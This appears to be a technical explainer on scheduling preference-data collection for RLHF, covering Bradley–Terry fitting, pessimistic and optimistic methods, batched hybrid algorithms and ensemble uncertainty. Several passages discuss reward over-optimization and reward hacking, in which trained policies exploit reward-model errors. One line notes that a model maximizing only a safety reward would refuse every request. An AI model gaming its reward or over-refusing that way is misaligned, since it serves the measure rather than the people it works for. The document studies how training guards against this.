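# Batched and hybrid schedules for collecting preference data

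## What is collected, and what a schedule has to decide

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person reads a prompt and two responses to it and marks the better one. A developer fits a reward model, which scores responses, to many such judgements, then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers used some version of RLHF to train ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2.

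Developers buy preference judgements in a few large batches, often to add to an existing dataset, and retrain the model between batches. They hardly ever update the model after every judgement, as much of the mathematical theory assumes. A schedule sets how many batches to collect, how large each one should be, and what it should contain.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Each data point is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the labeller preferred. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reprints an example from a public Anthropic dataset, in which a user wants their girlfriend to cook more. One response suggests telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking, and the other vaguely recommends "more harmonious interactions". The labeller preferred the first. Some interfaces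 ask for a graded answer (early work on Claude used an eight-point scale), but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier to give than absolute scores.

To turn comparisons into scores, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the reward difference:

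P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred 50% of the time. A response with a reward higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 raises that to 95%. Many theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, so even the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time. That assumption makes labels very noisy, and the theorems' sample sizes reflect this noise.

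The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient simplification. Lambert points out that real preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be cyclic. Drift is especially a problem for a schedule, because two batches gathered months apart may not measure the same reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also studies a more general model, which includes Bradley–Terry as a special case. In it, each pair has its own preference probability, and no underlying reward has to exist.

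Fitting the reward means choosing the function r̂ under which the observed labels are most probable. In symbols, r̂ minimises the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. Suppose 100 labellers see the same pair and 73 choose the first response. The best-fitting reward difference is log(73/27), or about 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. Halving that interval takes four times as many labels. In practice no pair gets 100 labels. The reward model is a neural network, usually the language model itself with an added layer that outputs one number, and it has to generalise from some pairs to others.

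### What the trained model maximises

A policy π is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. RLHF does not look for the policy with the highest reward outright. It starts from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before any preference training, and charges for departing from it:

J(π) = average reward of π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

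The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over prompts and over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree. The weight β sets how strongly divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Xiong and colleagues add the example of a safety reward, where a model that maximised only the reward would refuse every request.

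The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a prompt with two possible responses, one with reward 0 and reference probability 0.9, the other with reward 1 and reference probability 0.1. At β = 1 the best policy gives the better response 23% of the time. At β = 0.5 the share is 45%, and at β = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, it is above 99.9%. With rewards between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues show, no policy of this form makes a response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, or less than e^(−1/β) times. That is a tight leash at β = 1, where the factor is 2.7, and a very loose one at β = 0.1, where it is about 22,000.

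Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. Developers either approximate the optimum with reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), or use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues. DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward as β log(π⋆/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

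Because of the same cancellation, comparisons reveal only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding any amount f(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. The best policy also stays the same, since Z(x) absorbs the change, so these differences are enough to determine it. Theorists choose one of the equivalent reward functions by convention. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), for example, requires the reward to average zero under some fixed distribution of responses.

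### Measuring what the comparisons have settled

To plan a batch, a developer needs to know which reward differences the existing comparisons leave open. Theory answers this most cleanly for a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, the features, which describe the prompt and response. In a language model they would be the activations just before the output layer. The d weights in θ are unknown. A comparison bears on θ only through the feature difference z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), and the covariance matrix of feature differences adds these up over all n comparisons:

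Σ = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + z_n z_nᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small positive constant that keeps Σ invertible. The uncertainty about a new difference z is then u(z) = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z). It is small when past comparisons pointed often in the direction of z.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) illustrates this with a two-feature example. One response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), so every comparison between them has the difference (0, 1). With λ = 1, 99 comparisons reduce the uncertainty in that direction from 1 to 0.1, but it stays at 1 in the direction (1, 0). This does no harm while all candidate responses have the same first feature value. But if the model starts to produce responses with features (2, 0), the 99 labels don't help compare them with (1, 0).

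A lemma by Zhu and colleagues turns u(z) into a confidence interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated reward difference is off by no more than

C × √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λS²) × u(z).

This product is the uncertainty width. C is a universal constant, S bounds the length of θ, the features have length at most 1, and γ = 1/(2 + e^(−S) + e^S). γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of S, and 1/γ grows from about 5 at S = 1 to about 150 at S = 5. When labellers nearly always agree, their labels carry little information about how large the difference is. The lemma takes the pairs as given. When earlier labels influence which pairs come next, Xiong and colleagues use a slightly larger width, with d log(B/δ) in place of d + log(1/δ), where B is the number of batches.

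Σ depends on which pairs people compare, not on how they answer, so a developer can calculate how much a proposed batch would narrow the width before paying for it. The same calculation measures coverage, which is how well the comparisons determine rewards for the responses the best policy would give. Coverage is good if u(z) is small when z is the average feature difference between the best policy and the reference policy.

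All this assumes that the features are fixed. Zhu and colleagues fix them only to make the analysis tractable, whereas real reward training usually changes the whole network, including the features. Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for neural networks an open problem. The usual substitute is to train several reward models separately and measure how much their predictions differ.

### Offline, online and hybrid learning

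A static dataset is a fixed set of n_off comparisons that exists before the work begins. Offline learning uses only a static dataset, online learning only new comparisons, and hybrid learning both. The distinction depends on whether people label anything new during training. Xiong and colleagues class PPO run against a finished reward model as offline because, although it continually samples new responses, the reward model scores them and no person sees them.

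A round is a full cycle of sampling responses to m prompts, having people label them, refitting the reward and updating the policy. One round can contain thousands of gradient steps, each a small adjustment of the network's weights. B rounds of m labels give N = B × m new labels. The two extremes are continuous updating, where m = 1, and a single round, where m = N. Comparisons between responses sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and they go stale as training moves the model away from the version that generated the responses.

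### Why labels arrive in batches

Labelling at scale takes a long time to set up. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a developer must first decide who will label and with what qualifications, what the instructions ask for, how to check the labels, and how to combine conflicting judgements. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a data firm screened about 200 candidates and kept 70, and its quality-control team reviewed each finished batch. Lambert estimates that a typical contract costs about $500,000 over several batches, and notes that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they settle their goals and methods. Changing the instructions halfway through a batch would waste still more labels.

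Each round also requires retraining, however little data it collects. This means fitting a reward model and then optimising a large language model against it, or at least running DPO again. Rounds can still be fairly frequent; Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic and Meta as having worked on a roughly weekly cycle.

Somebody then has to test the updated model, because it writes the responses for the next batch. If the update broke it, labellers will make m judgements comparing broken responses. Testing is also part of Xiong and colleagues' batched algorithm. They prove that at least one round yields a good policy, but not that the last one does, so the algorithm ends by picking the policy that performs best on held-out data.

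A schedule therefore costs roughly N times the price of a label plus B times the fixed cost of a round. The fixed cost makes a small B attractive.

### Regret and the final gap

A schedule can aim for a small final gap or for low regret. The gap of a policy π is J(π⋆) − J(π), its shortfall on the KL-penalised objective. The final gap is the gap of the policy produced at the end. Regret is the sum of the gaps of all the policies used to collect data, counting each policy's gap once for every comparison collected with it.

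Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two trials. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients, and every poor treatment does harm. In a test of face creams, only the product that goes on sale matters. RLHF has both cases. When ChatGPT users choose between two answers shown side by side, they came for help and a bad answer serves them poorly, so regret counts. When paid labellers read the responses, a bad answer costs the developer the same wage as a good one, so the developer should care only about the final gap.

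Low regret leads to a fairly small gap, because a policy picked at random from the N used has an expected gap equal to the expected regret divided by N. But pushing regret as low as possible can make the final choice worse. Bubeck and colleagues study a choice among a finite number of options with noisy payoffs and prove that the smaller the guaranteed regret, the larger the unavoidable final gap. The best regret-minimising methods try each inferior option only about log N times, which is too few to rule it out firmly. When N is large, their final gap therefore shrinks at best like a power of N, while equal sampling makes it shrink exponentially. Bubeck and colleagues also find that with small or moderate budgets, the regret-minimising methods can still achieve the smaller gap.

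The KL penalty probably softens this conflict, because every policy that could be optimal gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, and so still sometimes samples the inferior ones. At β = 0.1, that minimum is too low to help much.

Published regret bounds may not count all of the loss to real users. Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows only as log N when the current policy writes one response of each pair and the reference policy writes the other, but they count only the regret from the current policy's response. A user who sees both also gets a reference-quality answer every time, and the loss from those answers grows in proportion to N.

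### What has to be decided

Xiong and colleagues give their hybrid experiments 25,000 static comparisons and a budget of 52,000 new labels. A developer in that position could buy everything in one round, or in 52 rounds of 1,000, and has five things to settle:

- What to do with the static dataset. If its coverage is good, a cautious policy trained on it (pessimism: estimated reward minus the uncertainty width) may already be close to the best, and new labels only polish it. If coverage is poor, the dataset is little more than a starting point.
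- Which pairs to label. Two near-identical responses have a feature difference near zero and teach almost nothing. The alternatives range from sampling the current model twice to seeking out uncertain responses on purpose (optimism: estimated reward plus the width).
- How many rounds, and of what size. More rounds let later pairs depend on earlier labels. Each one also costs a retraining, a test and another briefing.
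- How to weight old comparisons against new ones. If the reward really is fixed and linear, an old comparison is worth exactly as much as a new one with the same feature difference. Any reason to discount it has to come from outside that model: drifting preferences, rewritten instructions, or features that have changed with the network.
- When to stop. A developer with a target final gap ε can stop once the uncertainty width is small enough to guarantee it. More often the budget runs out first, or a new round no longer beats the previous one in testing.

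## Learning cautiously from a dataset already in hand

A developer who holds 25,000 static comparisons can fit a reward and train a policy before paying for any new labels. The obvious method, maximising J with the fitted reward r̂ in place of the true reward, treats the estimate as exact even for responses that hardly appear in the data.

### Why the plain fit goes wrong

Suppose a model can answer in 21 styles. The dataset has thousands of comparisons for one style, so its estimated reward is almost exactly its true reward of 0.50. The other 20 are rare. Each has a true reward of 0.40 and an independent, unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of those 20 estimates averages about 0.59, and 97% of the time at least one exceeds 0.50. A developer who releases the style with the highest estimate will nearly always release one of the worse styles, because picking the highest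 estimate favours those with large upward errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same failure, in which a poor option with very few samples beats a good one with many by luck.

A language model has far more than 21 ways to answer, and training can move it far from the data. Xiong and colleagues cite a case in which PPO moved a model more than 25 units of KL divergence from its starting point. A typical response from the trained model was over 70 billion times as likely as it had been under the starting model.

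More data does not necessarily help a policy that maximises the fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four responses in which such a policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, for every dataset size above one. On the same problem, the shortfall of a pessimistic policy shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the dataset size. This example has no KL penalty. In their work on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues prove that with the penalty, the fitted reward suffices without pessimism if the data cover the best policy.

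DPO has the same weakness, though it never fits a separate reward model. Xiong and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, the labels determine only the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses that occur in the data. If labellers compare only the first two of three possible responses, a policy that gives the third 1% of the probability and one that gives it 99% can have the same loss.

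The effect is visible in real training runs. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many language models. With every base model they tried, the trained model's win rate against its starting version rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly.

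### The pessimistic method

Xiong and colleagues start from an identity. Let π̂ be the policy trained on some reward estimate r̂, and let π be any policy to compare it with, such as the best one. Then

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − β × KL(π ‖ π̂),

where E_π is an average over prompts and over π's responses. The first term is how far r̂ underrates the responses of π. The second is how far r̂ overrates the responses of π̂, and this is the troublesome one, because training selected π̂ for its high r̂. If r̂ is a lower bound on the true reward, the second term cannot be positive. The price is a larger first term, but that depends only on how well the data cover π.

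The algorithm goes as follows. Write w(z) for the uncertainty width of a feature difference z.

1. Fit the reward to the static comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the n_off pairs, and from it the width w.
3. Choose a reference vector ν, usually the average features of the reference policy's responses.
4. Find the policy that maximises estimated reward minus width minus the KL penalty.

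The reference vector ν fixes the zero point for rewards. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so without a zero point, a lower bound on the reward of a single response has no meaning. In the earlier example of 99 comparisons between responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), with λ = 1, the uncertainty u of the first response is about 1.005 without a reference vector. Nearly all of it comes from the first feature, which the two responses share. With ν = (1, 0), u is 0.1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as ν.

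Step 4 has two versions. The first penalises the policy as a whole. It averages the features over all prompts and all of the policy's responses to get φ̄(π), then subtracts the single width w(φ̄(π) − ν). The second penalises each response. It replaces r̂(x, y) with r̂(x, y) − w(φ(x, y) − ν), then solves the usual KL-penalised problem.

Xiong and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the loss in both cases. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a reward that is linear in fixed features of length at most 1, a weight vector of length at most S, and exact maximisation in step 4. For any λ > 0 and any comparison policy π in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, the whole-policy version satisfies

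J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 w(φ̄(π) − ν),

and the per-response version satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 E_π[w(φ(x, y) − ν)] − β × KL(π ‖ π̂).

The width in the first bound is never larger than the average width in the second because, by Jensen's inequality, the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths. Suppose half of π's responses differ from the reference by z and the other half by −z. Any error in the estimated reward along z then cancels out when averaged over the policy's responses, so the whole-policy version applies no penalty, while the per-response version applies a penalty of w(z).

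The whole-policy version also guarantees that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy that supplied ν, however poor the data, because the right-hand side is zero when π is that reference policy. The per-response version lacks this guarantee because the reference policy's individual responses still have positive widths.

The theorem's constants are too loose to set the penalty in practice. With S = 1, d = 100 features, 95% confidence, and the universal constant set to 1, the width is about 52 times u. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 then takes roughly 1.1 million comparisons, all with a feature difference of length 1 in the one direction that matters. Real models have thousands of features. Developers therefore keep the shape of the penalty and tune its size.

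The bound shrinks as 1/√n_off when coverage is good. Later work improves this rate by making fuller use of the KL penalty. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a gap of order 1/n_off, with a matching lower bound, for a pessimistic method that requires the data to cover only the best policy.

### A worked example with two styles

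Suppose a developer measures the rewards of two answering styles relative to the same reference response, and the width after n comparisons is 1/√n.

| Style | Comparisons | Estimated reward | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| B | 100 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Based on the estimates alone, the developer would release B. A cautious developer would compare the lower bounds instead and release A, which is worth at least 0.49. With a KL penalty, the developer would release a mixture of the two styles. If the reference policy uses both equally and β = 0.1, B's share of the mixture is 62% using the plain estimates and 40% using the lower bounds.

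Caution favours releasing A here, even though that choice has the larger worst-case loss. B's true reward could be as high as 0.65, in which case releasing A forgoes up to 0.16. Releasing B risks at most 0.06, if B's true reward is 0.45 and A's is 0.51. The case for pessimism depends on there being many styles like B. In the example with 21 styles, subtracting two standard errors means a rare style needs an estimate above 0.70 to win, which cuts the chance of releasing a bad style from 97% to under 3%.

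If every interval contains its option's true value, the plain choice can fall short of the best option by up to the width of the best option's interval plus the width of the interval for the option it picked. The pessimistic choice can fall short by at most twice the width of the best option's interval. The plain method therefore needs data on every policy it might pick, which theorists call all-policy coverage, while the pessimistic method needs data only on the best policy, which they call single-policy coverage.

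### Running it with PPO or DPO

The whole-policy penalty is awkward to compute because it depends on an average over every prompt and response. It therefore doesn't give individual responses the scores that PPO requires. With the per-response penalty, the developer gets these scores by subtracting the width from the reward model's output, then runs PPO as usual.

It also works with DPO. Write Γ(x, y) for the width of a response. Applied to the penalised reward r̂ − Γ, DPO's usual rearrangement turns r̂ into β log(π/π_ref) + Γ, plus a term that cancels within each pair. The loss for a pair is then

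−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) + Γ(x, y_w) − Γ(x, y_l)).

This is ordinary DPO plus a margin, which is the preferred response's width minus the rejected one's. If the labels imply a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, plain DPO raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. If the preferred response has a width of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the factor drops to e^7, about 1,100. When the rejected response is more uncertain, the margin is negative and the policy moves further away from that response than it would under plain DPO.

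The PPO and DPO routes are equivalent only in theory. PPO keeps sampling from the current model, so the penalty applies to any uncertain response the model starts to produce. The DPO loss contains margins only for pairs in the dataset, so its effect on other responses depends on how the network generalises. DPO with a margin also needs a source for Γ, which usually means training reward models after all.

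### Ensembles in place of the width

In practice, researchers use disagreement within an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models, as a proxy for the width. Xiong and colleagues describe a method by Coste and colleagues, who train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of the models' scores from the mean score. This significantly reduced over-optimisation with both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

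Two other rules are to take the ensemble's mean or its lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both of these and the variance penalty from one formula. They treat the reward as uncertain and let an adversary shift its distribution towards low values, with a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence. In the worst case, the effective reward is −β log E[e^(−r/β)], which approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which gives 1/(2β) as a default weight for the variance penalty.

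That default penalizes small uncertainties less than the width does and large ones more, because it grows with the square of σ. If the widths of styles A and B were standard deviations and β were 0.1, A would score 0.4995 and B 0.5000, nearly a tie. The Gaussian shortcut can also be very inaccurate when the models' scores fall into separate groups. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, while the shortcut gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

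Small ensembles measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance computed from five models at about 71%, and note earlier findings that ensemble members can share the same mistakes. Each model's scores for a given prompt can also include an arbitrary constant. A developer should therefore subtract each model's score for a reference response to that prompt before measuring the spread, or differences between the constants will count as uncertainty.

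Barla and colleagues avoid reward models. They split the dataset into separate parts, run DPO with a small margin on each, and combine the resulting policies by giving each response roughly the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of model answers, the combined policy beat its starting model 76.1% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while two earlier cautious variants of DPO won 70.7% and 69.7% of the time. Two or three parts were enough, and for two of the models more parts made the results worse because each policy then had less data. The method's guarantee covers only finite lists of prompts and responses. The combination is also a sampling procedure rather than a single trained network, so a developer planning further rounds cannot continue training from it.

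### When the dataset is too narrow

A pessimistic method is still limited by the data's coverage. Theorem 1 holds for every comparison policy, but the bound is small only for policies that the data cover, so the method finds a policy close to the best covered one. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a pessimistic policy avoids poorly sampled regions even if the true rewards there are high. Style B may be better than style A, but if its estimate stayed at 0.55, it would need 278 comparisons for its lower bound to pass A's, and the static dataset will never have more than 100.

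Barla and colleagues measure coverage by summing π⋆(y | x)²/π_data(y | x) over responses and averaging over prompts, where π⋆ is the best policy and π_data is the distribution that generated the data. If the best policy always gives a response that makes up 1% of the data, the result is 100, and their bound requires 100 times as many comparisons as it would if the data contained only that response. With a linear reward the requirement is weaker, because a response that nobody has labelled is still covered if it differs from the reference in directions that other comparisons cover.

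The KL penalty offers some protection by keeping the policy near the reference policy, but this helps only if the data are near the reference policy too. Many of the responses in UltraFeedback came from other models, including GPT-4. A small model trained on it can stay very close to its starting point and still produce responses unlike any in the dataset.

Several checks for narrowness need no new labels. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains one that applies to offline reinforcement learning generally, which is to compute the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. This eigenvalue measures how well the data cover their least explored direction. For comparisons, the matrix is Σ, built from feature differences. In the example with 99 comparisons, its eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and the 1 comes entirely from λ, so the data contain no information about that direction. This test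 is too strict for a language model, which has thousands of features and will always have some unexplored directions. Coverage matters only in the directions that separate good policies from the reference policy.

A more useful check is to train a candidate policy, sample responses from it and from the reference policy on the same prompts, and compute u for the average feature difference. If u is five times what the developer would accept, the dataset needs about 25 times as many comparisons in that direction. The developer can also train one policy with the penalty and one without. If the policy trained without it appears much better than the reference, but the one trained with it barely differs from the reference, most of the apparent improvement is where there is little data.

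With neural networks, developers can compare the ensemble's disagreement on the candidate's responses with its disagreement on held-out pairs from the dataset. This is a rougher guide, because responses can evidently be closer to the training data without the ensemble agreeing more about them. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three DPO policies with increasing β. As β increased, the responses moved closer to the reward models' training data, but disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. Three settings are weak evidence, and the paper's main claim, that caution offline makes later reward hacking worse, fits poorly with its own curves, in which the least cautious policy was by far the most erratic.

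Validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss selected a worse model than the best one available. The validation pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so they have the same gaps.

If these checks leave doubt, a small batch of new comparisons will settle most of it. The developer asks people to compare 400 of the candidate's responses with the reference policy's, which measures the win rate to within about 5 percentage points. If the reward model predicted 80% and people choose the candidate 65% of the time, the reward model is wrong about the candidate's responses, and more training on the old comparisons is unlikely to fix it.

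## Choosing the pairs of responses to label in each round

The safest policy to release is a poor guide to what to label next. In the example with two answering styles, A has a lower bound of 0.49 and B has a lower bound of 0.45, so a cautious developer releases A. If the developer then labels only A's responses, the next 1,000 comparisons narrow A's width from 0.0100 to 0.0095, while B, which may well be better, still has only 100 comparisons.

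### Subtract the width to release, add it to label

The developer can use the same uncertainty width for both decisions, subtracting it from the estimated reward when choosing what to release and adding it when choosing what to label. The upper bounds are 0.51 for A and 0.65 for B, so the developer collects the new labels for B. After 1,000 more comparisons, B has 1,100 in total and a width of 0.03. If B's estimate is still 0.55, its lower bound is now 0.52, which is above A's 0.49, and the developer releases B. If B's estimate instead falls to 0.45, its upper bound is 0.48, which is below A's 0.51, and B gets no more labels.

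With the KL penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), both choices are mixtures. The policy that generates responses for labelling uses B 80% of the time, and B's share of the released policy rises from 40% to 57% after the new labels.

The signs differ because overrating a style does more harm at release than during labeling. If a developer releases a model that uses an overrated style, users get worse answers until the next update. Collecting labels on that style uses up some of the labeling budget, but the labels correct the estimate. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for optimism, which is that either the optimistic view is right and the reward is high, or it is wrong and the feedback is useful.

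That argument assumes that labelling a response reduces the uncertainty that made it attractive. Labelling would always do this if people gave absolute scores, but when people compare two responses, it depends on the other response in the pair. Much of the disagreement about optimism in RLHF is about how to choose that other response.

### A batched algorithm with two policies

Xiong and colleagues' batched hybrid algorithm uses one policy to learn the task and another to make the comparisons informative. It starts from the static dataset, or from nothing, and repeats these steps for B rounds:

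1. Draw m prompts.
2. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far, static and new.
3. Compute the main policy, which maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty.
4. Choose a second policy.
5. For each prompt, sample one response from each policy and have a person compare them.
6. Add the m new comparisons to the data.

After the last round, the developer tests the main policies from all the rounds on held-out data and releases the best.

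The main policy in step 3 uses the plain estimate, with no width added or subtracted. Only the second policy uses optimism, and the held-out test replaces pessimism at release. A developer who cannot test every round's policy could instead run the pessimistic offline method on all the comparisons at the end, with the slightly larger width that adaptively chosen pairs require.

Step 3 always measures the penalty from the original reference policy. Xiong and colleagues contrast this with a method that measures the penalty from the previous round's policy. With that method, the policy changes little in each round, but the changes add up, and over many rounds the method in effect maximises the reward with no penalty.

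Step 4 has two versions. Option I uses the reference policy as the second policy, so every comparison measures how much better or worse the main policy is than the reference. This option does not explore deliberately, so it relies on the static dataset for coverage.

Option II looks for the policy about which the data are least informative, relative to the main policy. Write φ̄(x, π) for the average features of π's responses to prompt x, and π_b for the main policy in round b. The second policy π̃ maximises the average over the round's prompts of

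w(φ̄(x, π̃) − φ̄(x, π_b)),

subject to β × KL(π̃ ‖ π_b) being no larger than that same average width. The limit makes the second policy earn its distance from the main one. With β = 0.1, an average width of 0.5 allows a divergence of up to 5, and a width of 0.05 allows only 0.5, so the two policies draw together as the data accumulate. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best policy always satisfies this limit. The search therefore never has to leave the set of policies that could still be optimal.

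The analysis ignores how bad the second policy's responses are, so Option II suits paid labellers better than live users.

Nobody can solve Option II exactly for a neural network, because the width has no closed form. Xiong and colleagues list what developers do instead. The Claude team compared models from different points in training, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Another substitute is best-of-n sampling from the main policy, which diverges from that policy by at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8 this bound is 1.2, so at β = 0.1 best-of-8 sampling meets the limit wherever the width is at least 0.12. But it is a loose substitute, because it picks the response with the highest estimated reward, which may not be an uncertain one.

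### What the two options guarantee

Theorem 2 covers Option I. It assumes Bradley–Terry labels, a reward that is linear in d fixed features, and a static dataset that covers the difference between the best policy and the reference policy. Let u_off be the uncertainty about the average feature difference between those two policies, computed from the static comparisons alone. The coverage condition is

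u_off ≤ C_cov / N^(1−α),

where C_cov is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. The condition implicitly requires n_off to be comparable to N. If a developer kept buying labels without enlarging the static dataset, the right-hand side would shrink and u_off would not. Xiong and colleagues show that α is about 1/2 when the two sizes match. They consider this realistic, since the Llama 2 team had 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million new ones.

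With probability at least 1 − 3δ, at least one round then produces a main policy whose gap is at most a constant times

√(d/(γ²m)) + c × u_all,

where c is of order √(d log(B/δ))/γ, and u_all is the same uncertainty as u_off but computed from the static and new comparisons together. (The theorem also subtracts a KL term, which only helps.) The coverage condition bounds the second part by c × C_cov / N^(1−α), in a version of the theorem that has d² in place of d in the first part. That version ignores all the coverage that the new labels add.

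New labels are worth buying even when the static dataset is good because they add coverage. Suppose 250 of 25,000 static comparisons point in the direction that separates the best policy from the reference policy, each with a feature difference of length 1. The uncertainty in that direction is then 0.063. As the main policy approaches the best one, pairing its responses with the reference policy's produces more comparisons in that direction. One round of 1,000 such comparisons would cut the uncertainty to 0.028.

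Theorem 3 covers Option II and needs no static dataset. With a round size of m = d/(γ²ε²), it guarantees with probability at least 1 − 3δ that some round has a gap of at most a constant times ε. The total number of labels is of order d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

The number of rounds comes from a limit on how often a linear model's predictions can be highly uncertain. The analysis averages the m comparisons in each round and treats the average as one very precise observation. Over B rounds, the squared uncertainties u² of these observations add up to at most about d log B, because each observation reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. Once B ≥ d log B, the average of u² is at most about 1, so at least one round has u of about 1 or less. With the chosen m, the width in that round is about ε.

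If d = 10, the reward bound S = 1, ε = 0.1 and all the constants are 1, then 1/γ² is 25.9 and each round needs about 26,000 labels. The theorem defines the number of rounds as the smallest whole number n with n ≥ d log n. As printed, that gives n = 1, since log 1 = 0. The larger root must be the intended one, and for d = 10 it gives 36 rounds, or about 930,000 labels in total.

| Features d | Reward bound S | Target gap ε | Rounds | Labels per round |
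|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 36 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 36 | 103,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 648 | 259,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 36 | 22.6 million |

All of these schedules are too expensive for any developer to use. Under them, a stricter target requires larger rounds rather than more rounds, and in this analysis a wide reward range makes the schedules extremely expensive. Other analyses make fuller use of the KL penalty and show that as few as two stages of sampling can be enough.

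### Optimism without computing a width

Option II is hard to run because of the width. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid computing one. They change how the developer fits the reward, choosing the r that maximises

log-likelihood of the labels ± α × V(r).

Here V(r) is the value of J that the best policy would reach if r were the true reward, and α is now a positive weight. The sign is plus for online learning and minus for offline learning. Among rewards that fit the labels almost equally well, the plus sign shifts the estimate towards those with higher V(r), and the minus sign towards those with lower V(r). Where there are many labels, the likelihood falls steeply away from its peak, so the extra term hardly changes the estimate.

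The two styles illustrate the size of the effect. We treat their widths as standard errors, set β = 0.1 and α = 10, and measure rewards from the same reference response as before. The extra term shifts each style's estimate by about α times its squared standard error times its share in the resulting policy. Under the plain estimates, B has an estimate of 0.55 and a 62% share of the policy. The plus sign, used for labelling, raises these to 0.63 and 78%, while the minus sign, used for release, gives 0.50 and 50%. A's estimate moves by less than 0.001 in either case.

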